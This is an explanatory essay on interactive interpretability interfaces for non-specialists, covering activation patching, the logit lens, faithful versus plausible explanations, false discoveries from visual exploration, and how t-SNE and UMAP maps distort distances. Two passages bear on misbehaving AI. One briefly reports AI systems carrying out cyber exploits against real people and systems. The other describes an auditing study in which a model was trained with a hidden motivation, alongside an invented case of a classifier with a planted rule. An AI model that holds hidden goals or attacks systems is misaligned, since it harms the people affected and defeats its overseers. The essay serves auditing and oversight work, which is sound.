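# Interactive interfaces that let non-specialists explore the inside of AI models

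## What is shown, to whom, and what would count as success

Interactive interpretability interfaces let people explore the inside of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, by clicking, dragging or typing. They grew out of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network represents at each point in its computation and which of those representations affect its output. The findings are usually presented as tables of numbers, heat maps or dense graphs, which few people outside the field can use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of the company's own earlier tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

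Designers have tried to make such findings accessible to non-specialists, people without training in machine-learning research. Their attempts range from maps of word meanings to explorable explanations, which are texts with a working simulation inside. The need is no longer only educational. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, noted that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and saw a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Misalignment is behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended.

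### One sentence inside a language model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a browser tool of the same name with the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of". Before a language model processes the sentence, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The splits differ between models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, four tokens represent "Colosseum", the last of them "um", so the whole sentence has ten tokens.

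For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. After training, tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. The ten lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises all of them. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and another part revises each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. The fragment "um" means nothing by itself, but its activation can draw on the fragments before it to represent something about a Roman amphitheatre.

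After the last layer, the model converts the activation for "of" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Rome" has the highest probability. To write more, the software adds "Rome" to the text and runs the model again. The model also predicts the next token at every earlier position, including what comes after "The", but a chat window doesn't show these predictions.

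The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so a seven-word sentence split into ten tokens produces 1,260 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

Printing out an activation's numbers would help nobody. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers, but each one gives the brightness of a particular spot, so a screen can turn the list back into a recognisable picture. The numbers in an activation have no such arrangement, and one number seldom stands for one idea. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarise the usual hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number helps represent a great many of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call raw activations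 "opaque to a human reader". An interface therefore has to show a translation of the activations, and someone has to choose how to translate them.

### Three audiences

*The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) surveys 200 papers on visual displays and lists the people such work might serve roughly by expertise, from beginners through domain experts to model developers. What people have to do after looking at a display is more useful for judging it than how expert they are.

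A curious member of the public wants an accurate picture of how these systems work. They are not relying on any single output, so a small model or a prepared example is enough, provided that the simplification does not give them a false general idea, such as that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

An everyday user, such as a nurse with a suggested dose or a student with a suggested proof, must decide whether to rely on the model's answer. A sign that separates good answers from bad ones and takes seconds to read would help them much more than knowing what a layer is.

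Auditors, who may work for a regulator, a newspaper or an outside testing firm, examine a model on behalf of others and must justify their conclusions to those people. They have more time than the nurse, but they need more than an impression. They need to state what they measured, on which inputs, and what result would have counted against the finding, and they should expect the model's developer to contest it.

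A display can work well for one of these people and not for another. PatchLens lets its user do activation patching, which means copying one activation from one run of a model into another and watching the output change. A single copy, at one layer and one token, is enough to show a learner that the model used the information there. It would not support an auditor's general claim about the model, because the same spot may not matter for another pair of prompts, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. Researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and prompts before they generalise.

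### From the model to a belief

Four steps lead from the model to what a person ends up believing about it: a method measures something, a drawing encodes the measurement, an interaction selects what appears on the screen, and the reader draws an inference. The logit lens, the other technique in PatchLens, is a small example of all four. It takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into words the way the model normally does only at the end. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 gives "France" first and "Paris" third.

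The method itself is an approximation. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses in later layers may never appear among the top words. The display leaves out more. PatchLens prints only the top word in each cell of a grid, with darker shading for higher probability, so the cell for "Tower" shows "France", and users have to click to see "Paris". Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, so users of a large model must choose which to skip. They also choose the prompts, and a stray space at the end of a prompt changes which token the model predicts. Someone who tries twenty prompts and remembers the striking one is also selecting from the results.

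Inference is the step where the reader goes from "this conversion ranks Paris third" to "by layer 20 the model knows where the tower is, and uses that to answer". The grid supports the claim about ranking, but an intervention such as patching is needed to support the claim that the model uses the location to answer.

Readers can also draw conclusions about the world that an explanation of a model doesn't support. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes this problem. Two models might predict a disease from scans equally well, one because it has picked up the mechanism of the disease and the other because it has picked up something that merely accompanies it. Even if the explanation of each model is perfectly accurate, a doctor who takes it to describe the mechanism of the disease will be right in one case and wrong in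 the other, and testing the predictions and the accuracy of the explanations won't distinguish the two cases.

Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will make the same leap. Some recent tools turn activations into fluent English, and press coverage has presented this text as the model's actual thoughts. A regulator who believes this, they warn, will treat the text as testimony and clear the model if nothing in it is incriminating.

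An error at any step can mislead the user, and the screen gives few clues about where it happened. When a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but a beginner cannot distinguish that result from a badly built prompt or a broken tool. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe a similar build-up of errors in model development, where weaknesses in the raw data carry over into later stages and accumulate in the predictions.

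### Four kinds of outcome

User studies measure success in different ways that sound similar. The easiest is to ask people whether they like what they were shown. The System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements, gives a score from 0 to 100, with 68 as the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. To measure preference between two versions, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) used a five-point scale from strong preference for one explanation to strong preference for the other.

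Reported trust is also a rating, but users rate the system rather than the display. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues adopt a definition from automation research, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Questionnaires simplify this considerably. In the same study of explanations, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the autonomous system" on a seven-point scale after each scenario.

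Testing comprehension requires questions with right answers. Lincroft and colleagues wrote thirteen multiple-choice questions covering nine learning objectives, such as understanding that a language model produces text one token at a time. They separately asked people to rate their own ability to explain each objective. Those self-ratings belong with the opinions, because people may feel able to explain something they can't.

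Performance tests give participants a task involving the model that they can get wrong. In one common test, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter variant for explanations that a model writes about itself, in which people must predict from the explanation how the model will behave. Another test is to find a fault that the experimenters planted. Anthropic trained a small model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor, itself an AI agent, succeeded only if it named the motivation. It did so 12% to 15% of the time with a tool that translates activations into text, and under 3% of the time without it. These figures don't measure how well a person would do with the tool.

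An interface can improve one of these outcomes without improving another. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found that heat maps made people feel more able to predict a text classifier than bar charts did, but their predictions were no better. They also found that people who trusted the system more predicted it less accurately. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared two ways of laying out a chatbot's reasoning and found that people preferred the layout that led them to worse judgments about when to trust it. Such differences may help explain the inconsistent results that *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports across studies of trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

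An invented case shows how wide the gap can get. A city housing office uses a language model to sort tenants' letters into urgent and routine. For a test, engineers plant a fault: they retrain the model to mark as routine any letter that mentions a lawyer. A designer then adds orange highlights on the words that supposedly drove each verdict. The highlights really come from a second program, which has learned from examples what people consider important and has no connection to the sorting model. Two hundred caseworkers take part, half of them with highlights. The results (also invented) look like this:

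| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, 0 to 100 | 66 | 85 |
| "I trust this system", 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Questions on how the sorter decides, answered correctly (guessing gives 25%) | 41% | 30% |
| Verdicts on new letters predicted correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 64% | 55% |
| Caseworkers who found the lawyer rule | 14 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The first two rows alone would be a reason to recommend the highlights. The results in the other rows are poor because the orange highlighting falls on "gas", "leak" and "baby", but never on "lawyer". A caseworker who sees "gas leak" highlighted in a letter marked routine assumes that the sorter considered the leak and judged it minor. Without the highlights, people had to compare letters themselves, and a few noticed the pattern.

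### Faithfulness, plausibility and calibrated trust

The orange highlights were plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper suggests that the worst case may be a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction, as when a judge is shown such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

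A faithful explanation can look absurd. Faithful highlights would have marked the word "lawyer" in letters about gas leaks, and caseworkers might well have complained that the display was broken. But those highlights would also have shown an auditor what was wrong with the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can be wrong while the explanation of its error is perfectly faithful.

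Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, so their judgments can only measure plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights bear no relation to the model's reasoning. This display might serve an everyday user well, but an auditor could not use it as evidence of how the model works.

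Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. If an explanation highlights "gas" and "leak" as the reason for a letter sorter's verdict, they can delete those words and run the sorter again. If the verdict and its probability barely change, those words were not what mattered. They can also keep only the highlighted words and see whether the verdict stays the same. Another test is to make a trivial change to the input that doesn't affect the output, and see whether the explanation changes. Each test relies on an assumption that can fail. Deletion, for example, assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, but the words in "not urgent" do not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can lead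 to different conclusions across tasks and models. Any explanation short enough to read also leaves something out, so there will always be some input for which it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

More trust is not always better, so an interface should be judged by whether it produces calibrated trust, which is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. Trust ratings alone cannot show this. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers of unequal quality and did not always place more trust in the better one. Accuracy alone cannot show it either, because two users can be equally accurate but accept different numbers of errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. One user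 accepts all 100, and another accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both make 80 correct decisions, but the first accepts every error, while the second accepts half of them and rejects 10 right answers. For this reason, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports how often people accept wrong answers alongside their accuracy, and Wang and colleagues count over-trust and under-trust separately. The housing office's highlights made calibration worse, because they raised trust from 4.1 to 5.9 in a sorter that treated a gas leak as routine whenever the tenant had mentioned a lawyer.

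## Principles of visual exploration and the false findings it can produce

The fourteen caseworkers who found the lawyer rule without highlights compared letters until a pattern stood out. Exploratory interfaces speed up that kind of comparison by letting a user sort, group and inspect hundreds of examples in an afternoon. The user can quickly follow up whatever looks odd, but can just as easily find patterns that mean nothing.

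Most of the design principles come from visual analytics. *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008) defines the field as combining automated analysis with interactive displays to help people understand and make decisions about very large, complex data. Its founders had film catalogues, GPS records and airline routes in mind, but the principles also apply to neural networks. Suppose a hospital asks one of its pharmacists to examine a chatbot before the wards start using it. She has a browser-based catalogue of 12,000 features. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Each feature has a page with a short label and the passages of text on which it was most active. She wants to find a feature linked to medical advice, preferably one that is more active when the advice is unsafe.

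### Overview, zoom, filter, details

The best-known rule is "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman (1996) repeated it ten times in *The Eyes Have It*, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. For the pharmacist, the overview might be a map that shows every feature as a dot and places similar features close together. She zooms in on the region about health, filters out features that are almost never active, and clicks on one of the remaining dots to read its passages.

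A search box would be quicker, but it only finds labels containing words she has thought of. Typing "medical" would miss a feature labelled "instructions with quantities", which might be the one that responds to "take two tablets". Search is better when people know exactly what they want. Shneiderman gives the example of a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where it is, and may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map.

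Shneiderman listed three further tasks: seeing how items relate, keeping a history of the user's actions, and extracting a selection for use elsewhere. He observed that most prototypes kept no history. This matters because, without a history, it is hard to tell how many charts the pharmacist looked at before she found a good one. The rule is based on a designer's experience rather than an experiment, and Shneiderman called it only a starting point.

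For data too large to draw in full, Keim revised Shneiderman's mantra to "Analyze first, Show the Important, Zoom, filter and analyze further, Details on demand". Keim and colleagues give the example of a large collection of GPS records, which form an unreadable tangle when plotted all at once. Their software first extracts the places where people stopped, then groups the stops to find frequently visited places, and only then draws a map.

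For the pharmacist, the software might run medical and non-medical passages through the model, score each feature by how much more active it is on the medical ones, and show her the top fifty. This could save her days of clicking, but whoever wrote the score has decided what she will see. A feature for unwarranted confidence might be just as active on legal and financial advice, so it would score near zero and be left off her list, even though a hospital would want to know about it. Keim and colleagues warn that every representation favours one interpretation over the others. They propose letting users manipulate the display as well as the data, which here would mean letting the pharmacist change the score.

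### From a finding to knowledge

*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) describes the user's reasoning as three connected loops. In the exploration loop, the pharmacist acts on the display and observes the response. She opens feature 4,417 and notices that its passages include "take two tablets" and "apply twice daily". This is a finding, an interesting observation that she has not yet interpreted. It becomes an insight when she uses her own knowledge to interpret it and concludes that the feature seems to represent dosage instructions.

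In the verification loop, she treats that insight as a hypothesis and works out what else would have to be true. The feature should be active on dosage instructions in Spanish and inactive on a recipe that says to add two eggs. Either test could prove her wrong. In the knowledge generation loop, she decides whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis as knowledge, and uses what she has learned to form new hypotheses.

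Sacha and colleagues say that a cluster someone notices in a display should at first be treated only as a hypothesis. *The Visual Analytics Process*, from the European visual analytics research project VisMaster, is stricter and requires users who begin by exploring to confirm their hypotheses with an automated analysis.

Software tends to support exploration much better than verification. Sacha and colleagues examined Jigsaw, a program for investigating collections of documents, and found many views for exploring but no built-in way to record a finding or a hypothesis. Users had to pin saved views to a board and connect them by hand. Verification is hard to support partly because people form too many kinds of hypothesis for designers to anticipate easily. A feature catalogue that shows only the passages where a feature was most active also supports verification poorly. For example, a pharmacist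 couldn't check whether a feature responds to a recipe with two eggs unless she could type the recipe in herself.

### How much the software should steer

A beginner with 12,000 dots in front of her may not know what to do next. Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics*, define guidance as a computer-assisted process that helps to close a gap in the user's knowledge during an interactive session. She may not know the target (which feature would be worth finding) or the path (how to get to it). They distinguish three degrees of guidance and illustrate them with a car:

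| Degree | In the car | In the feature catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | Street names and traffic lights appear on a screen | The map labels its regions and greys out features the pharmacist has already opened |
| Directing | The car gives turn-by-turn directions, with alternative routes | The software suggests five features to open next, with a preview of each |
| Prescribing | The car drives itself, but the driver can take the wheel | The software takes her through a fixed series of steps: read the passages, write down a prediction, test it on new text |

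The right amount of guidance can change within a session. Ceneda and colleagues recommend more when users get lost and less when they feel confined. They also insist that guidance should leave the reasoning to the user. By that standard, software that opened feature 4,417 and labeled it as representing dosage instructions would have given too much guidance.

Fixed steps give beginners less to learn before they can start, which is why PatchLens includes guided activities. They also help auditors, because a standard procedure makes results easier to compare and reproduce. But fixed steps lead users only to the kinds of fault the designer expected. An auditor who follows a procedure for finding dangerous doses may never notice that the chatbot gives different advice to patients who write in poor English.

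### Arguments that readers can operate

An explorable explanation puts the guidance into a written text. Victor (2011) wrote *Explorable Explanations* to help people read actively, by questioning an author's assumptions and trying alternatives. One of his examples is an analysis of a California proposal to charge car owners an extra $18 a year to fund state parks. Readers who wonder why the charge is $18 can drag it up or down, or change the price of admission, and the next paragraph updates with the new budget and number of visits.

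Victor didn't think interactivity was enough. He complained that most interactive widgets leave people in a sandbox to work things out for themselves. In an explorable explanation, the author still has to make an argument and guide the reader through it, and the text should make sense to someone who never uses the interactive parts.

In a 2024 postscript, he wrote that people now seemed to use the term for any article with interactive pictures, usually a lesson. He had meant "a written argument whose assertions are backed by explorable computational models". Readers would be able to inspect and edit the facts, assumptions and calculations, and so rebut the author by changing the model. Trials of explorable lessons measure how well they teach, not whether they help readers challenge a claim.

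Victor's original idea suits the pharmacist's report to her hospital. She might write that feature 4,417 was active on 83% of dosage instructions and 4% of other sentences. Those percentages depend on how strong the activity must be to count and on which sentences she tried. In a PDF, the hospital's managers would have to trust both choices. In an explorable version, they could move the cutoff, add sentences from their own wards and see whether the claim still held. But they could change only what she had made adjustable, so they could not tell from the controls whether she had tested 300 features and reported only the best one.

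### Why searching produces findings

Suppose the pharmacist has collected 200 of the chatbot's answers, 100 safe and 100 unsafe. For each feature, the interface draws a chart with safe answers in one column and unsafe answers in the other. Each answer is a dot, placed higher when the feature was more active. Suppose none of these features is related to safety. The columns will still differ a little by chance. Say that in one chart in twenty, they differ enough for her to think she has discovered something.

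Each chart has a 0.95 chance of not striking her. If the charts are independent, the chance that none of the 40 strikes her is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 0.13. So when the data contain no real patterns, she has an 87% chance of making at least one false discovery, and she will make two on average. The chance of at least one passes 50% at the fourteenth chart.

Letting the software search first makes false findings more likely. Of 12,000 meaningless features, about 600 would show a difference large enough to arise by chance in only one chart in 20. If the software ranks all the features and shows the user the top fifty, every chart will look convincing, because even the weakest will show a difference that arises by chance only about once in 240 charts.

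Real features are not independent, because several may respond to the same words. She would still average two false discoveries in 40 charts, but they would tend to come in groups. If three related features all seem more active on unsafe answers, she may be counting one coincidence as three pieces of evidence.

Counting charts also understates how much the pharmacist has searched. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comparisons within a view from comparisons between views. She could notice several patterns in a single chart: one column might be higher, be more spread out, or have a clump of dots near the top.

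An analyst's choices as she explores can also produce false findings. After an unremarkable chart, she might leave out questions about children, or compare the highest activity in each answer instead of the average. In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) apply a metaphor from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. Each choice is a fork, and an analyst who takes only one path may still be misled if different data would have led her down another. Pu and Kay also recall that John Tukey, the statistician who championed exploratory analysis, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

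With real data, researchers seldom know which patterns are genuine, so they cannot easily count the false ones. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by generating datasets about shopping and sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records each, from mathematical models they controlled. Participants explored a dataset with a drag-and-drop tool that drew bar charts and heat maps, and wrote down the insights they considered reliable. The researchers checked each insight against the model that had generated the data and found that over 60% were false.

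The percentage would depend on the number and strength of the real relationships in the data, so it wouldn't necessarily be 60% for a feature catalogue. Knowing a subject might help people dismiss some coincidences as absurd, but it can also make a coincidence more persuasive. If a feature for Latin abbreviations happened to be more active on unsafe answers, a pharmacist would think of misread prescriptions.

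### Testing a pattern found by eye

Running a statistical test on the same data in which a pattern was found is little help in checking whether the pattern is real. Zgraggen and colleagues give the example of a charity worker who looks at ten years of donor records, with a different thank-you gift each year. In the year the gift was a USB drive, noticeably more new donors gave again. The records are random, but a colleague tests that year's figures and gets a p-value of 0.028, which means that a result at least this extreme would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The customary limit is 5%, so the gift appears to work. But the charity worker picked that year because it stood out among the ten, and the p-value is calculated as if it were the only year examined.

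One remedy is to explore one half of the data and test on the other. The pharmacist could look at as many charts as she liked for 100 of her answers, write down one precise prediction, and check it on the remaining 100. However many charts she had looked at, a meaningless pattern would have only a 5% chance of passing the check. With half as many answers, though, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide, so she may miss a real but modest effect. She can also use the second half for only one test. If her prediction fails and she goes back to look for a better one, the second half can no longer serve as an independent check.

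Auditors of language models have an advantage over charities with ten years of records because they can write new questions and run the model again, provided they still have access to its activations. The new questions have to resemble the ones people will really ask, or the test will be fair but irrelevant.

Another remedy is to keep all the data together and require stronger evidence. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 40 charts, each would need a p-value below 0.00125, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5%. With 12,000 features, the limit falls to about 0.000004, and many real effects would not meet it.

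The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among those the analyst accepts. She sorts her 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. She accepts the last result whose p-value is within its limit, and every result before it on the list. In the charity example, this correction raises the p-value for the USB drive from 0.028 to 0.306, so it no longer counts as a discovery.

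Both corrections require a count of every comparison, including those in charts that the analyst closed after a second. When Zgraggen and colleagues counted all of their participants' comparisons, the correction worked about as well as testing on a separate dataset, but they had to translate what people had seen into statistical tests by hand. An interface that kept the history Shneiderman asked for could record which charts the pharmacist opened, but not which parts of each chart she had considered and dismissed.

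*Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a lineup test, modelled on police identity parades, that doesn't require anyone to list those patterns. To test one of her charts, the pharmacist has a computer randomly shuffle the labels "safe" and "unsafe" among the 200 answers, which breaks any link between the feature and safety, and then redraw the chart. The computer does this 19 times and hides the real chart among the 19 decoys. A colleague who has never seen the real chart then picks the one that looks most different. If the feature has nothing to do with safety, the real chart is just another random arrangement, so the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it.

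An ordinary test requires the analyst to specify the pattern in advance, whereas the colleague viewing a lineup can respond to any pattern, such as a gap, a clump or a few extreme dots. This is legitimate because he can be misled by the same kinds of patterns in the decoys. Buja and colleagues treat the viewer and the chart together as the instrument, and measure how it behaves when there is nothing to find. The idea is older than computer graphics. Buja and colleagues recount how, in 1954, Scott and colleagues tested a theory of galaxy clustering by plotting about 2,700 fictitious galaxies by hand and comparing the result with a processed photographic plate.

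Picking out the real chart is stronger evidence when there are more decoys. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) asks readers to find the real map of cancer deaths in Texas among six, which a guesser would manage one time in six. Adding viewers helps less than it might seem, because the same accident in the data may catch everyone's eye. The chance of three people all picking the real chart out of twenty by luck can therefore be higher than 1 in 8,000.

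A lineup can also mislead if the pharmacist submits the most striking of 40 charts, because that chart will probably stand out among ordinary decoys even if it is meaningless. To make a fair decoy, the computer must shuffle the labels, draw all 40 charts and keep the most striking. Someone else must view the lineup, since the pharmacist would recognise her own chart.

A companion exercise from Buja and colleagues, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, may be more practical for beginners. Before seeing the real chart, people look at a series of charts made only from random data and learn how much structure chance can produce. A feature catalogue could open with a page of these random charts. *Tools for Graphical Inference* (Wickham, 2025) provides free software that generates them for both methods.

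Displays can also show uncertainty directly. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave people an exploratory task with many comparisons and paid them according to their decisions, so accepting findings on weak evidence cost them money. Showing uncertainty could improve their decisions and led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons.

### The expectation behind a surprise

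Hullman and Gelman (2020), in *Interactive analysis needs theories of inference*, reject the division between a reckless exploratory stage and a careful second stage that corrects it, which these remedies can seem to imply. They argue that a chart can surprise people only if they expected something different, so a person who notices a pattern is already checking the data against a model, usually an unstated one. By "model" they mean a statistical account of how the data should look, not a neural network. Gelman repeated the argument in a 2025 post titled *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing*.

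Hullman and Gelman criticise software that its makers have "optimized for easy pattern finding", because it encourages shallow analysis. They want interfaces designed around checking those patterns. Auditors should still browse as well as run the tests they planned. Buja and colleagues point out that planned tests can miss something obvious because nobody thought to look for it, which they call "missed discovery". An auditor who tested only for wrong doses, however rigorously, could still overlook advice that was dangerous in some other way.

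Stating the expectation also shows when a comparison with random noise is too easy to pass. The pharmacist's shuffled charts represent the expectation that safety makes no difference to the feature's activity. Suppose the chatbot's unsafe answers are also longer, and feature 4,417 is more active in any long answer. Her colleague would easily pick out the real chart, and the pattern would hold up on new questions, even though the feature had nothing to do with safety. To rule this out, she would have to shuffle the labels only among answers of similar length, so that the decoys showed the difference that length alone produces.

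## Maps of embeddings: what distance and clusters do and do not mean

The pharmacist's map of 12,000 features is a projection, a flat picture of embeddings that are too long to draw, say 4,000 numbers each. Because of how the software places the dots in the most popular kinds of projection, it is roughly safe to take nearby dots as similar, but not to take clumps as categories or wide gaps as big differences. Most people would do all three, because they would read the projection like a road map.

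A flat map of a 4,000-dimensional embedding space must distort some of the distances between points, and each mapping method distorts different ones. On a flat surface, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, whereas four can in three dimensions and 4,001 can in 4,000 dimensions.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) flattens embeddings onto two axes, much as a shadow flattens an object. The horizontal axis is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the vertical axis is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Two features that differ only in a direction the map leaves out land on the same spot, so dots that overlap may still have very different embeddings. Dots never land farther apart than their embeddings are, so a gap on the map reflects a real difference. Software usually reports how much of the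 total spread the two axes cover. If the figure is 15%, the map leaves out most of the spread.

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It is designed to keep each point's close neighbours nearby, but not to preserve most other distances.

The software starts in the original space, where it divides each feature's "closeness" among all the others. Another feature at distance d gets a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), a bell curve of width σ, and its share is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose feature 4,417, which represents dosage instructions, has only three others around it: tablet names at distance 1, cooking measures at distance 2 and bus timetables at distance 3. With a width of 1, their weights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, so their shares are 81%, 18% and 1%.

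The user controls the width indirectly by setting the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The software widens or narrows the curve around each point until the point has that many. Formally, perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the shares. It is about 1.7 in this example, but real maps often use 5 to 50. The share from one feature to another may differ from the share in the other direction, so the software averages the two and divides by the number of points. The result is the pair's neighbour probability, p. The p values for the whole map add up to 1.

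Next the software puts the dots on the page in a rough starting arrangement and calculates a second probability, q, for each pair from the distance d between them. The pair's weight is now 1/(1+d²), and q is again that weight divided by the total over all pairs. This curve falls much more slowly than the bell curve, which gives the dots more room to spread out.

The software then moves the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between p and q, which it measures by adding up p × log(p/q) over all pairs. If two close neighbours have p = 0.1 and the map places them so far apart that q is only 0.01, they add 0.1 × log(10), or 0.230, to the total. If two points that are far apart in the original data have p = 0.01 and the map places them so close together that q is 0.1, they add 0.01 × log(0.1), or −0.023. Bringing distant points together still doesn't reduce the mismatch overall, because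 the q values also add up to 1, so raising q for one pair lowers it for others. But separating close neighbours increases the mismatch far more than bringing distant points together does.

UMAP, which dates from 2018, also starts by working out which data points are near each other. According to *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster that compares the two methods, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in how it then places the dots. UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes each dot away from a random sample of the others, without making the values for all pairs add up to a fixed total. The clumps are usually further apart than in t-SNE, according to *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists. The guide also warns that a second run on the same data may produce a slightly different picture, and that the distance between two types of cell on a UMAP plot is meaningless.

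### What the arithmetic lets a reader infer

The mapping method heavily penalizes separating close neighbours, so most of them stay together on the page. It only lightly penalizes placing distant features near each other, so some of those will be there too. The dots around feature 4,417 are a reasonable list of candidates for related features, but the pharmacist still has to open each one and check.

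The size of a clump is uninformative, because the width of the bell curve adapts to each point. If all three distances around feature 4,417 were ten times as large, the software would make the curve ten times as wide and arrive at the same shares:

| Data | Tablet names | Cooking measures | Bus timetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distances | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything ten times as far away | 10 | 20 | 30 |
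| 100 added to every squared distance | 10.05 | 10.20 | 10.44 |
| Share of closeness, in all three cases | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A tight group of near-identical features and a loose group of vaguely related ones can therefore fill the same area.

Gaps between clumps mislead for a different reason. In the example, bus timetables are three times as far away as tablet names, and tablet names have about 55 times the weight. To reproduce that ratio with the slower curve used on the page, a map that puts tablet names half a unit away must put bus timetables about 8 units away, which is sixteen times as far. The map hardly distinguishes between larger original distances. A feature at distance 6 has a weight of about 0.00000002 and one at distance 12 has practically none, so swapping them on the map barely changes the error that the layout is meant to minimize. The positions of distant clumps therefore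 depend largely on the starting arrangement.

The table's third row of distances comes from a more damaging result about t-SNE. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Bus timetables were three times as far away as tablet names before the addition and are only 4% farther after it, yet the map is the same. So any dataset with strong clusters has an "impostor" that produces an identical map but has clusters as weak as one likes. Bergam and colleagues built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the two maps were almost impossible to tell apart. The impostor kept the order of all the distances, so every cell still had the same nearest neighbours, but the map could not show how much nearer they were than the other cells.

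The number of clumps is not dependable either. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far enough apart in the original data, but a map can also show separate clumps when the data has no clusters. Starting from 200 points that were all equally far from one another, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances by about 1% and obtained maps with strikingly different shapes. They also took a dataset with two real clusters in many dimensions and added a single point at its centre, which made the two clumps on the map merge into one. In data like that, each point is closer to the centre than to the other members of its own cluster, so the added point becomes a neighbour of every other point.

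A t-SNE map can hide unusual features. However isolated a feature is, the software widens the curve until it finds neighbours, so the feature's shares still add up to 100%. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the rest, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a clump. An auditor looking for the strangest features would do better to sort them by distance to their nearest neighbour in the original space, which doesn't require a map.

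### What people read off the maps

*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough experiment on how people read these maps. Sixty people, nearly all graduate students, worked with eight datasets, each drawn by twelve methods as plain grey dots. They used a lasso to select the clusters they saw, the cluster that a highlighted dot belonged to, the cluster nearest to a given one, and the densest cluster. The researchers checked each selection against the original data and measured precision, the share of selected dots that belonged to the right cluster.

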